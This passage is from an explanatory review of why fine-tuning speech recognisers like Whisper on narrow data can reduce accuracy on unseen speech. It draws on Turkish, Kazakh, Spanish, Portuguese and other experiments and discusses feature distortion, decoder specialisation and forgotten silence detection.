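| MediaSpeech | media channels on YouTube | 9.02 | 12.17 | 11.93 |
| Common Voice 17 | read sentences | 8.73 | n/a | 9.53 |
| Medical (private) | medical speech | 6.05 | 6.18 | 6.03 |
| TurkishVoice | computer-generated news | 11.92 | 11.54 | 10.67 |
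| Yeni Split 0 (private) | noisy real-world recordings | 12.82 | 11.87 | 11.35 |

The model ranked first on MediaSpeech, with 26% fewer errors than its base, and first on the average of all five sets. A developer choosing by that average would have picked it, but on the noisy private set it made 8% more errors than its base and ranked fourth, behind three unmodified versions of Whisper.

Gündüz mostly compares the fine-tuned model with large-v3, which overstates the losses because narrowing is defined relative to the model's own base. On the computer-generated news, the model is 1.25 points worse than large-v3 but only 0.38 points worse than its base. On the medical set, it is slightly better than its base. The leaderboard therefore contains one sizeable loss and one small one.

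The Common Voice win is weak evidence of better recognition, because the model trained on part of that collection and some speakers appear in both the collection's training and test portions. The maintainer describes the noisy set as about 18 hours of real-world recordings, but nobody else can listen to them or run another model on them, so the loss there is hard to assess. Gündüz treats that result as a warning sign and bases the argument on other tests.

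### The same model family on twenty versions of one test

The main public test came from the National Software Certification Center (UYSM). Its staff took 100 utterances, about 20 minutes of speech, from the Turkish portion of FLEURS and made 20 versions of each. One was clean, and three had added noise, at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 dB. Four were compressed at different bit rates with Opus, a format common in internet calls, and the other 12 combined noise with compression. UYSM was not wholly independent, because it belongs to Gündüz's institution and supplied the computing hardware. According to the paper, though, UYSM had no part in choosing the models, and Gündüz had none in designing the test.

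Gündüz submitted the leaderboard entry and four related models:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Compression | Both | All 20 | Excess over base, all 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified base | 6.55 | 9.12 | 7.11 | 13.01 | 10.92 | |
| Varied mixture | 7.43 | 10.66 | 8.30 | 14.35 | 12.24 | 1.32 (0.19 to 2.69) |
| Noise-trained | 7.95 | 11.91 | 8.95 | 15.22 | 13.11 | 2.18 (0.79 to 3.93) |
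| Average of two fine-tunes | 8.71 | 11.52 | 9.17 | 15.22 | 13.13 | 2.20 (0.79 to 3.97) |
| Leaderboard entry | 9.18 | 12.03 | 9.36 | 15.59 | 13.49 | 2.56 (1.14 to 4.22) |
| Mostly synthetic news | 10.58 | 14.33 | 11.04 | 17.31 | 15.27 | 4.35 (2.87 to 6.16) |

The unmodified base model beat all five fine-tuned models in every group of conditions. Its error rate on noisy recordings (9.12%) was about the same as the leaderboard entry's on clean ones (9.18%).

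Fine-tuning had made the model worse at this material generally, not just in noise. The entry trailed its base by 2.6 points on clean speech, 2.9 with noise, 2.3 with compression and 2.6 with both, so the gap hardly depended on the quality of the recording. Even the model that Gündüz fine-tuned on noisy copies of its training data did worse in noise than the base.

Gündüz estimated the uncertainty by randomly drawing 100 utterances from the set with replacement, 10,000 times, and recalculating the differences each time. All five intervals for the full grid lie above zero, but a hundred utterances are too few to show much more than that. On the clean recordings alone, the intervals for the two smallest losses include zero, and adding more noisy copies of the same sentences does not add speakers or vocabulary.

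The entry should have had a small advantage on this test, because its training data included 8.3 hours of FLEURS speech and Gündüz used the FLEURS development set to decide when to stop training. Formatting probably doesn't explain the losses either. When Gündüz rescored the varied-mixture model with UYSM's normaliser, the model's WER rose from 12.24% to 12.61%, a change much smaller than its 1.32-point deficit.

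Gündüz argues that the models rank by how narrow their training was. The worst was trained further on 478 hours, 53% of it computer-generated news, while the best used the most varied mixture. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The intervals compare each model with the base, not with one another, and the difference between 13.11% and 13.13% is too small to be reliable. All five models descend from the leaderboard entry, so they are closer to one fine-tune and four continuations of it than to five separate trials. They also differ in their LoRA settings and number of training steps.

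Training with noise explains much of the ranking as well as variety does. The two models with the lowest error rates were both trained on artificially degraded copies of speech, and the third is an average of the noise-trained model and the leaderboard entry. Neither of the worst two had this training, as far as Gündüz's account of their recipes shows.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its most solid result is limited to a family of Turkish fine-tunes, which got worse on clean and degraded readings of 100 utterances. In-house tests on audio from the training sources had not revealed this loss. A public leaderboard that Gündüz later built on the same test grid gives some further support. On it, three of the four fine-tuned models with a documented base did worse than that base on noisy, compressed speech. The exception was Gündüz's own later model, which used a larger base and a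 different training recipe.

### The Kazakh replication

To test whether the Turkish result would hold in another language, Gündüz repeated the experiment in Kazakh, using public test sets built by other teams. This time Gündüz fine-tuned the full Whisper large-v3 on a small, uniform training set of 12.5 hours of read speech from Common Voice and FLEURS, and chose the final version using held-back recordings from the same two corpora. A third corpus, KSC2, played no part in training or selection. Its test set contains 15.9 hours of speech from six kinds of source.

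| Test speech | Base WER (%) | Fine-tuned WER (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 48.89 | 48.02 | −0.86 (−2.92 to +1.21) |
| FLEURS | 33.19 | 31.90 | −1.29 (−2.20 to −0.43) |
| KSC2, all sources | 57.39 | 58.64 | +1.25 (+0.62 to +1.87) |
| KSC2 parliament | 85.36 | 79.70 | −5.66 (−10.35 to −1.19) |
| KSC2 crowdsourced | 46.08 | 47.16 | +1.08 (+0.43 to +1.71) |
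| KSC2 television news | 52.42 | 53.72 | +1.30 (+0.52 to +2.04) |
| KSC2 radio | 66.44 | 68.07 | +1.63 (−0.76 to +3.66) |
| KSC2 talk shows | 61.99 | 64.93 | +2.94 (+0.55 to +5.00) |
| KSC2 podcasts | 64.14 | 68.18 | +4.04 (+2.78 to +5.24) |

Kazakh shows the same pattern as Turkish on a smaller scale. WER fell by 1.29 points on FLEURS and rose by 1.25 on KSC2, which is only about 2% more errors. The gain was also small, so this was light fine-tuning with a small loss elsewhere. Gündüz measured the base model's WER on Kazakh FLEURS at 33.19%, close to the 33.1% another team had reported for it.

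If the six results were independent and fine-tuning had no real effect, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Gündüz therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. This raises the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 99.17% and makes the intervals wider. The wider intervals still excluded zero for the losses on podcasts, television news and crowdsourced speech. They included zero for the changes on talk shows and radio, and for the apparent improvement on parliamentary speech, where the interval ran from −11.93 to +0.81.

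Gündüz attributes the differences between sources to how closely each resembles the training data. The training data was read aloud, parliamentary speech is formal and prepared, and podcasts are conversational, so recognition worsened most on the speech least like the training data. This explanation fits the podcast result well but the crowdsourced result less well. Gündüz describes the crowdsourced part of KSC2 as read-style, yet recognition also worsened there, and the loss remained after the correction. Nobody measured the acoustic distances, so the ordering rests on judgement about which sources sound alike.

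*Replay to Remember* (2023), an older experiment on German, found a similar loss within one language. Fine-tuning all of Whisper on a German corpus called SVC-de lowered WER on that corpus to 2.2% but raised it on German Common Voice. The loss was greatest when the researchers trained the whole model or every decoder layer.

### Impaired speech in Spanish

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might seem less likely to damage a model. López, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *S-DiverSe* on speech affected by neurological disease. Their test corpus, also called S-DiverSe, contains 3.2 hours of Spanish speech from YouTube by 22 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, Parkinson's disease or the after-effects of a stroke.

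They trained the models on two other collections. TORGO supplied 13.7 hours of English words and sentences from people with and without dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speech. NeuroVoz supplied 2.3 hours of Spanish speech, recorded in hospital, from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The models they adapted were Whisper large-v3 and Voxtral-Mini, a speech language model with a Whisper encoder.

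They also wrote a few rules that delete consecutive repeats of words and phrases from the output. These rules alone cut the unmodified Whisper's WER on S-DiverSe from 36.43% to 22.01%. Because every fine-tuned result in the study includes the same clean-up, 22.01% is the proper baseline. The LoRA model's 32.30% is therefore worse than the unmodified model's WER, although it looks like an improvement when compared with the raw 36.43%. The WERs below, in per cent, all include the clean-up.

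| Model | Training | TORGO | NeuroVoz | S-DiverSe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | none | 20.00 | 19.15 | 22.01 |
| Whisper | full fine-tuning | 10.78 | 20.55 | 125.68 |
| Whisper | LoRA, all layers | 12.20 | 16.17 | 32.30 |
| Whisper | LoRA, encoder only | 13.01 | 18.90 | 85.87 |
| Voxtral-Mini | none | 22.09 | 6.87 | 23.73 |
| Voxtral-Mini | full fine-tuning | 11.84 | 4.01 | 26.81 |
| Voxtral-Mini | LoRA, all layers | 15.96 | 3.53 | 41.51 |
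| Voxtral-Mini | LoRA, encoder and connector | 16.37 | 5.59 | 25.04 |

Full fine-tuning nearly halved Whisper's errors on TORGO but made it so much worse on S-DiverSe that it produced more errors than there were words. LoRA on all layers kept most of the TORGO gain and did far less harm on S-DiverSe. With Voxtral-Mini, however, LoRA on all layers did more harm than full fine-tuning. Restricting LoRA to the encoder nearly preserved Voxtral-Mini's accuracy on S-DiverSe but not Whisper's.

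No method was reliably safe, though the methods are hard to compare because they were trained with different settings. López and colleagues gave LoRA a learning rate 30 times as high as full fine-tuning and allowed it up to ten passes through the data instead of three. The firmer, more general result is that none of the adapted models in the table beat its unmodified base on S-DiverSe.

López and colleagues first suspected that the predominantly English training set was the cause. But adding 7.3 hours of Spanish Common Voice readings to the training data for the encoder-and-connector version of Voxtral-Mini raised its WER on S-DiverSe from 25.04% to 28.97%. Training that version on NeuroVoz alone gave 23.92%, about the same as no training. They concluded that recording conditions and speaking style mattered more than the balance of languages.

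Utterance length may also have contributed. The TORGO recordings average about three seconds, and many are single words, while the S-DiverSe segments average about 26 seconds and a few last several minutes. A model that has just trained on isolated words and short sentences could easily make mistakes on a long interview answer, whatever the speaker's condition.

Whisper's losses with LoRA can be larger still. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025), researchers adapted it to three specialised datasets, one of which mixes Egyptian Arabic with English. They then retested it on material that the original model handled well, averaging a WER of about 11%. After ordinary LoRA training, the averages were 23%, 34% and 63%. The matrices that LoRA adds are small, but they can evidently change a model's output a great deal while they are active.

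### What the Irish and Portuguese studies measured

Gündüz cites two earlier studies as measurements of the same loss in speech recognition. Both report losses, but mainly in other languages, and one also found clear improvements on unseen speech.

In *Learn and Don't Forget*, Qian, Tang and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Irish, a language it did not support, using 12 hours of readings from FLEURS. WER on Irish fell from 110.4% to 43.7%, but WER on LibriSpeech rose from 3.7% to 8.8%, the result Gündüz quotes. The increase varied widely across other English tests. WER rose from 5.6% to 13.0% on Artie's read sentences, from 4.1% to 6.1% on English FLEURS, and only from 4.0% to 4.2% on TED talks. WER on Spanish rose from 2.8% to 4.1%.

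The worst loss was in Welsh, a Celtic language like Irish, where WER rose from 27.5% to 96.8%. Qian and colleagues had estimated which weights matter most for each language, and found more overlap between Irish and Welsh than between Irish and English. Similarity to the training data hurt performance here, whereas Gündüz interpreted the Kazakh results as showing that similarity protected the model. Both findings may hold, because a model can confuse two related languages in a way that it can't confuse two styles of the same language.

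Part of the damage to English may come from the set-up. Whisper uses a marker that names the language, and it has none for Irish, so the model that scored 43.7% was trained to write Irish in response to the English marker. The small change on TED talks suggests that this did not ruin its English, but the experiment is an extreme case and a poor guide to what happens when, for example, an English model is specialised for English podcasts.

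Qian and colleagues also trained a LoRA version, which reached 54.8% on Irish. They regard LoRA as harmless to the other languages because it leaves the original weights intact. That is true if the software switches the added matrices off for speech in other languages, but not if the matrices have been merged into the original weights, as in Gündüz's model.

The Portuguese study is closer to the question of domains. Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on ten European Portuguese corpora together, about 350 hours from more than 6,000 speakers. These are its average error rates, in per cent:

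| Test speech | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese, the ten training corpora | 15.62 | 8.54 |
| European Portuguese, five unseen corpora | 25.21 | 17.65 |
| African and Asian Portuguese | 29.00 | 23.96 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 22.17 | 27.00 |
| English | 7.17 | 8.83 |
| 21 languages of FLEURS | 12.06 | 16.25 |

Gündüz reports the last three rows correctly but leaves out the unseen European corpora, on which the model made 30% fewer errors. The largest improvements were on children's speech, where WER fell from 42.25% to 25.26% for ages 3 to 6 and from 12.15% to 4.40% for ages 7 to 10, even though the training corpora included none of these recordings. WER rose only on Common Voice, and only slightly, from 9.98% to 10.35%.

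Fine-tuning therefore improved recognition of European Portuguese in general and made it worse for Brazilian Portuguese and several other languages. That might suit a developer whose users speak European Portuguese, but not one whose users speak Brazilian Portuguese. The FLEURS row may overstate the loss of accuracy, because Carvalho and colleagues scored that test without a text normaliser.

The ten corpora are hardly a narrow domain, which probably helps explain the wide benefit. But the base model matters too. In *CAMÕES* (2025), the benchmark from which Carvalho and colleagues took their test set, fine-tuning cut Whisper's WER by 35% in relative terms. Fine-tuning Phi-4, a general model that accepts text, images and speech, improved its results on three of the benchmark's categories of speech but worsened them on two that were more demanding.

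### When narrow training helps on unseen speech

The clearest counter-evidence comes from Ghana, where Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) wanted to transcribe conversations about sexual and reproductive health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe (*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*). They had little suitable training audio, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, a compact multilingual recogniser, on about 90,000 samples of Bible recordings. They tested it on up to two hours of newly recorded health speech in each language.

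Bible readings are a very narrow training set and share little vocabulary with a discussion of contraception. Fine-tuning on them still lowered WER in all three languages, from 106.6% to 95.1% in Twi, from 99.1% to 88.1% in Dagbani and from 109.3% to 64.8% in Ewe. Character error rates, which give credit for partly correct words, fell too. In a small blind check, native speakers correctly identified the speaker's emotion from the transcript alone for 16 of 120 transcripts from the fine-tuned model and 8 of 120 from the base model. The improvement may therefore have been more than formatting, though 13% is a poor success rate.

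These are improvements on a model that barely worked. A recogniser with a WER of 107% in a language has almost no accuracy there to lose, and it will learn something about the sounds and spelling from nearly any recordings of that language. The Twi model remained unusable after fine-tuning. Moore and colleagues also give no results for languages such as English that the base may have handled well, so we can't tell whether the gains in Ghanaian languages came with losses elsewhere.

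In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, Davudova, Gruia and colleagues (2025) describe a second case in which the model performed poorly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the small and medium versions of Whisper on recordings of people naming pictures, usually with a single word. The best models reduced WER from above 90% to 8.8% for healthy speakers and 26.4% for people who had had a stroke. Every fine-tuned version also improved on single words from TORGO, which were not used in training, with WER falling from 96–98% to 73–80%.

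The best result on TORGO came from a model trained on synthetic speech covering 30 words in seven accents. That data is unlikely to have taught it much about impaired speech. It more probably learned to return one word for a very short recording, which would help on any single-word test. Some of the gain could also come from formatting. The unmodified models had WERs of 86% to 93% on clean synthetic words, which is surprisingly high for such easy audio, and a stray capital letter or full stop can cause a one-word answer to be scored as entirely wrong.

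The same base model that narrowed in Turkish improved on the same kind of test when fine-tuned in other languages. In *EuroSpeech*, Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on parliamentary speech in six less-resourced languages and tested it on FLEURS. WER fell by 41.8% on average. Parliamentary debate is a fairly narrow source, but there was a lot of it, and Whisper had more room to improve in these languages than in Turkish, where its WER on clean FLEURS recordings was already 6.55%.

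### Does a weak base model explain the difference?

A weak base model explains the Ghanaian and picture-naming results well, and probably helps to explain the parliamentary ones. It may also explain the odd Kazakh result, the improvement on KSC2's parliamentary recordings. Gündüz attributes this improvement to the recordings' similarity to read speech, but the base model's WER on them was 85.36%, the highest of the six sources. The model could hardly transcribe these recordings, so even a little more exposure to Kazakh might have helped, regardless of style.

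The base model's starting WER can't fully explain whether fine-tuning helps or hurts. Whisper's WER on Kazakh podcasts was already very poor, at 64.14%, and fine-tuning made it worse. Among Portuguese children aged 7 to 10, the base model had a reasonable WER of 12.15%, and fine-tuning cut it by almost two-thirds. The best comparison is within the Portuguese study, because the base model, training data and fine-tuned model are the same throughout. The base model's WERs on unseen European corpora and on Brazilian Portuguese were fairly similar, at 25.21% and 22.17%, but fine-tuning lowered the European figure by 7.6 points and raised the Brazilian one by 4.8. How similar the unseen speech was to the training data must have mattered there.

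A direct test would fine-tune one model on equally narrow data in several languages that it already recognises with varying accuracy, then measure the effect on comparable unseen domains in each language. None of these studies did that. The effect of model design would need to be tested separately, because in a further Kazakh experiment by Gündüz, training on the same 12.5 hours of speech raised Whisper's WER on unseen domains by 2.23 points and lowered a CTC model's by 3.46.

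## Why does narrow training cost accuracy on other speech?

Training fits a recogniser to the recordings in its training set and does not correct errors that can grow on other kinds of speech. Experiments suggest that the part of the network responsible differs between recognisers. Examples include the encoder of a transducer from 2020 and the text decoders of speech language models from 2026. In the clearest case, Whisper lost one specific ability, recognising silence, after fine-tuning on clips that contained almost no silence.

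### No penalty for errors on absent speech

A training algorithm lowers the network's average penalty on the training recordings, known as the training loss:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a recording, yᵢ its transcript, f(xᵢ) the model's output, ℓ the penalty for a mismatch and n the number of recordings. If all n recordings are podcasts, no term in the sum depends on how the model transcribes a telephone call. A large network can reach the same low loss with many different settings of its weights. Some of these settings work far better on telephone calls than others, but the loss is no lower for the better ones.

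A recogniser can keep relying on a cue that works only in its training data, because training never penalises it for doing so. In audiobooks, for example, pauses usually fall between phrases, so a recogniser trained on them could come to rely on pauses to mark phrase boundaries. That cue is less reliable in conversation, where people also pause in the middle of phrases.

An experiment by Gündüz, who used the same recipe to fine-tune Whisper large-v3 first on an 875-hour Turkish mixture and then on that mixture without its computer-generated speech, shows how closely gains follow the training data. The table gives word error rates (WERs) in per cent.

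| Test speech | Unmodified base | Full mixture | Without synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic news | 6.32 | 4.81 | 6.07 |
| Synthetic medical speech | 4.68 | 3.88 | 4.26 |
| YouTube speech | 20.28 | 17.06 | 16.98 |
| FLEURS readings | 8.26 | 8.34 | 8.33 |

Removing the synthetic speech lowered accuracy on synthetic speech and barely changed it on the rest. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

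The table also shows that this explanation is incomplete, since even without synthetic training data, the model did slightly better than its base on both synthetic tests. Leaving a kind of speech out of the training data removes the protection against getting worse at it, but something else must cause the decline. Accuracy on unseen speech can even improve a lot, as it did for Portuguese children's speech. Training on a little of a kind of speech doesn't guarantee that accuracy on it will hold, either. Gündüz's leaderboard entry got worse at FLEURS readings despite having trained on some.

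### Feature distortion

One candidate for the damage comes from research on images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network simple enough for exact results. Its first layer, a matrix B with k rows and d columns, converts an input x of d numbers into k features. Its second layer, the head v, weights the features and adds them up to give a single prediction:

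f(x) = vᵀBx

Pretraining has already produced a good B, and fine-tuning adjusts B and v together to reduce the squared error on new examples. Let rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on example i. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes B, is then

∇L = 2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Every term in the sum contains a training input xᵢ. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, then multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, and the features for u stay as pretraining left them. Features along the directions that the training inputs span change. The head adapts to these features as they change, but the network also applies it to the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

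A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network has one feature, and the pretrained B is (1, 1). This feature is perfect, because the network only needs a head of 2 to get every input right. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, such as (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 2.

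- Linear probing trains only the head. The head becomes 2, and the network is right in both directions.
- Fine-tuning trains both layers, here with the head starting at 0. The first entry of B, b₁, can change, but the second stays at 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 2. Solving these two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but for (0, 1) it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

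Fine-tuning has reduced the training error to zero, but it has also made the answer worse in a direction the training data didn't cover. If the head had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct, and fine-tuning would have changed nothing.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version, a lower bound on the error for inputs from a different source:

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

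L_ood is the mean squared error on the new source, and w is the correct overall set of weights. The number σ measures how far the new inputs extend in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is the largest angle between the space that the pretrained features use and the space of directions missing from the training data. The term ε measures the error in the pretrained features and is zero when they are perfect. The term φ measures how wrong the head is at the start, with φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²| for a starting head v₀ and a correct head v*. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early cannot remove the error. When φ is zero, the bound no longer implies any error.

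Tests on real image networks mostly agreed with the theory. Across ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar images, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. It was less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar images, averaging 59.3% compared with 66.2%. The two exceptions were collections built to closely resemble the training images. Even when the team used the unfamiliar images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of image.

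The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. In one collection of animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the simple theory also predicts that features in directions missing from the fine-tuning data should not move at all.

A larger difficulty is that the theory is hard to apply to Whisper. The bound depends on a head that starts out random or at zero, like a new classifier added to an image network. It therefore suits wav2vec 2.0, which needs a new output layer before it can transcribe anything. Whisper already has a trained decoder and output layer, so φ should start out small, and the minimum damage guaranteed by the bound is then small or zero. The image experiments also compare fine-tuning with linear probing, whereas acoustic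 narrowing is a loss relative to the unmodified model.

Part of the argument holds even without the random head. In any linear layer, the gradient is a sum of terms that each contain an input to that layer, so training changes the layer most along directions that are common in the training data. Whisper large-v3 represents each frame internally with 1,280 numbers, and hours of audio supply far more frames than that, so few directions are likely to be missing completely. Fine-tuning would then change the layer a lot along common directions and a little along rare ones, which could still leave the layers poorly matched to each other on unusual speech. None of the speech experiments discussed here measured this.

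### A decoder that learns the wording of its data

Whisper's decoder predicts each token partly from the text it has already produced, so fine-tuning can fit it to the phrasing of the new transcripts as well as the sound of the new recordings. After training on read sentences, it may favour their phrasing even when transcribing conversation. If this is the main cause of the lost accuracy, fine-tuning on the same data should reduce Whisper's accuracy on other speech but not that of a CTC model, which has no such decoder.

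Gündüz tested Whisper against MMS, a multilingual CTC model from Meta, in Kazakh. Gündüz first trained only 0.24% of MMS's weights, compared with 2.00% of Whisper's, and MMS hardly changed. Gündüz discarded that version and gave both models LoRA matrices of the same rank in the same kinds of layer, which raised MMS's share to 1.60%. Because MMS's pretraining data included FLEURS, the final experiment used only speech from KSC2, which Gündüz reports was in neither model's pretraining data.

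The training set held 12.5 hours of crowdsourced speech. The test set held 8.9 hours from the corpus's five other sources, such as radio and podcasts. Because both sets came from one corpus, they shared a transcription standard and collection method.

| | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| Design | attention encoder-decoder | CTC |
| Share of weights trained | 2.00% | 1.60% |
| Change in WER, points (95% interval) | +2.23 (+1.19 to +3.26) | −3.46 (−3.81 to −3.12) |
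| Mean change over three seeds (standard deviation) | +2.28 (0.08) | −3.60 (0.19) |
| Change in mean WER per utterance | +2.20 | −3.79 |
| Change in character error rate | +7.63 | −1.98 |

Whisper got worse on unseen Kazakh speech and MMS got better. The direction of change was the same in all three training runs for each model, which used different seeds to set the random choices in training. MMS improved on all five sources, while Whisper improved only on parliamentary speech.

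Whisper's character error rate rose by more than three times as many points as its WER. Gündüz takes this as a sign that the decoder has specialised in the language of the training set. The model may also have made more character errors in words it already got wrong, which WER would miss because it counts each wrong word once, or it may have produced runs of invented text. Separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions would help distinguish these explanations.

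The experiment shows that narrow data doesn't harm every recogniser, but it can't show that the decoder is responsible. The models also differ in their pretraining data and objective, number of weights, how they split text into tokens, and room for improvement. Room for improvement matters because fine-tuning tends to help models that start out weak. Training a similar share of the weights also doesn't ensure that the two models change at a similar rate.

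Other comparisons give the decoder explanation mixed support. SLAM-ASR, which generates its transcripts with a language model, did far worse on unfamiliar speech than a CTC model built on the same encoder. The shared encoder makes this a closer comparison than the one between Whisper and MMS, although the team was building new recognisers rather than fine-tuning finished ones. However, the wav2vec 2.0 model that made about twice as many errors as Whisper outside LibriSpeech was a CTC model, so narrow data can evidently make a recogniser fragile even without a decoder.

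Gündüz names two experiments that would isolate the cause, and ran neither:

- Fine-tune one Whisper model with its decoder frozen and another with its encoder frozen. If the loss on other speech disappears only when the decoder is frozen, the decoder is responsible.
- Fine-tune a transducer on the same data. A transducer uses its earlier output but has no attention decoder, so a loss there would implicate the reliance on earlier text rather than the attention mechanism.

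Both would still leave wording and sound entangled. Separating those would take recordings of the same sentences under different conditions.

### Forgetting what silence is

Whisper uses a special no-speech token to mark audio without speech. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) found that the unmodified Whisper large-v3 gave this token a probability of more than 90% on silent input. After LoRA fine-tuning on Swiss German broadcasts with Standard German subtitles, the probability fell to 8.8%.

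The fine-tuned model added words during silence because of how Akeret prepared the training clips. Akeret cut them at the subtitle timings, so half of them had 0.04 seconds or less of silence before the first word. A quality filter also discarded any television clip in which more than half the frames were silent. The model therefore had to produce a transcript for every clip and never had to use the no-speech token. The test clips, from a separate collection, began with 1.92 seconds of silence on average. During that silence the model wrote common phrases from its training data, such as the German for "It is" or "I have", and then transcribed correctly once someone began to speak.

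This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability during training on new data. The evidence is unusually direct, because Akeret measured the missing silence, the fall in the token's probability and the effect of removing silence from the test. Three measures helped:

- Trimming the opening silence of the test clips to 0.3 seconds removed seven of eight inventions of this kind and lowered WER from 30.47% to 27.34%. It left the model itself unchanged.
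- Knowledge distillation, which here trained the model to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original Whisper, produced no invented text in 5,750 test clips. WER stayed at about 27.5%.
- A smaller LoRA scaling factor also ended the inventions. LoRA software usually multiplies the added matrices by a constant, α/r, so that the adapted weights are W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a number chosen by the developer. Akeret reduced α/r from 2.0 to 0.2.

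Akeret thinks the excessive scaling is the root cause, but the runs do not establish that, because Akeret also changed the rank, increased the batch from 32 clips to 256, strengthened two other safeguards against overfitting and introduced SpecAugment, which blanks out random parts of the spectrogram during training. The distillation run kept the scaling at 2.0 and still invented nothing, so heavy scaling does not always produce the fault.

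SpecAugment could also explain the absence of invented text. A later run with full fine-tuning, which has no LoRA scaling, used SpecAugment with batches of 32 and also produced no invented text. SpecAugment blanks out stretches of the spectrogram, which then resemble short silences, so it may have partly made up for the lack of silence in the clips. Two more runs, one changing only the scaling and the other adding only SpecAugment, would test each explanation separately.

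### Short training clips and long recordings

Narrow training data can also lack long recordings. In *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) trained a transducer on Google voice searches with a median length of 4.8 seconds and tested it on computer-generated audiobook readings with a median length of 62 seconds. The readings were acoustically simple, so noise could not explain poor results.

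As training went on, the model kept improving on searches and getting worse on the readings. To find the cause, the team trained the whole model for 50,000 steps, then froze some components and kept training the rest. After 300,000 steps, WER on the readings was 45.1% when every component had kept training, 48.7% when only the encoder had, and 14.0% when only the prediction network had. The damage therefore came from continuing to train the encoder. Continuing to train the prediction network, which feeds earlier output into the next choice and is the component most like a language model, did little harm.

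A second transducer, trained on YouTube clips of at most 15.36 seconds, shows how such a failure can develop during training. On long videos its errors were mainly deletions. Chiu and colleagues took one video it had transcribed badly and fed the model the opening 10 seconds, then 11, and so on up to 29. The first few frames contained no speech, so the model should have given the blank label a high probability there, whatever the clip's length. That probability hardly depended on length after 50,000 training steps, but after 200,000 it varied widely, especially for clips longer than 15 seconds.

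This encoder processes the audio in both directions, so the length of a clip can affect how even the first frames are encoded. Because the blank probabilities were unreliable, an empty transcript could outscore the correct one during the search for the best output. In one case the search returned short, common phrases, including "subscribe", which nobody in the recording had said.

The length of a recording can cause a large share of a model's errors on unfamiliar speech. A transducer trained on LibriSpeech had a WER of 99.8% on YouTube videos. When software cut the videos into short overlapping pieces and joined the transcripts, the same model's WER fell to 33.0%. Most of the errors on the full videos therefore came from their length rather than from microphones or speaking style.

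Changes to training helped too. For the voice-search model, Chiu and colleagues combined SpecAugment, random noise added to the weights, and a method that carries the network's internal state over from one clip to the next, as if the clips were one long recording. WER fell from 48.6% to 11.9% on the audiobook readings and from 67.0% to 25.3% on YouTube, while on voice searches it rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

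*Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (2019) treats unfamiliar domains and long recordings as related but distinct causes of failure. More varied training data and simulated long audio each helped, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

These transducers use an older type of network, and Google trained them from scratch, so the freezing results can't be applied directly to a fine-tuned Whisper. They do show that specialisation in the encoder can reduce accuracy on other speech, which an explanation based only on the decoder would leave out.

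### Collapse, repair and drift

A model that gets worse after fine-tuning may have deteriorated sharply in the first few steps and never fully recovered, or it may have lost its earlier abilities gradually. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tried to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned three speech language models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, on 387 hours of speech in five Chinese dialects. They trained only the text decoder and kept the speech encoder and its connector frozen. Throughout training, they measured character error rates on the dialects and on Mandarin, which was absent from the fine-tuning data.

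The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At 10⁻⁵, FireRed-LLM learned the dialects smoothly and its Mandarin barely changed. Qwen3-ASR and MiMo-Audio had a mild early setback, partly recovered, and then slowly lost accuracy in Mandarin. At 10⁻⁴, error rates rose sharply in all three models within the first few steps. Three steps into training, Qwen3-ASR transcribed a Hakka sentence as the Chinese words for "today" and "only" repeated many times, a character error rate of 200%. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered, but their Mandarin remained worse than after training at 10⁻⁵, with no clear benefit for the dialects. MiMo-Audio never recovered, and at 10⁻³ none of the three models did.

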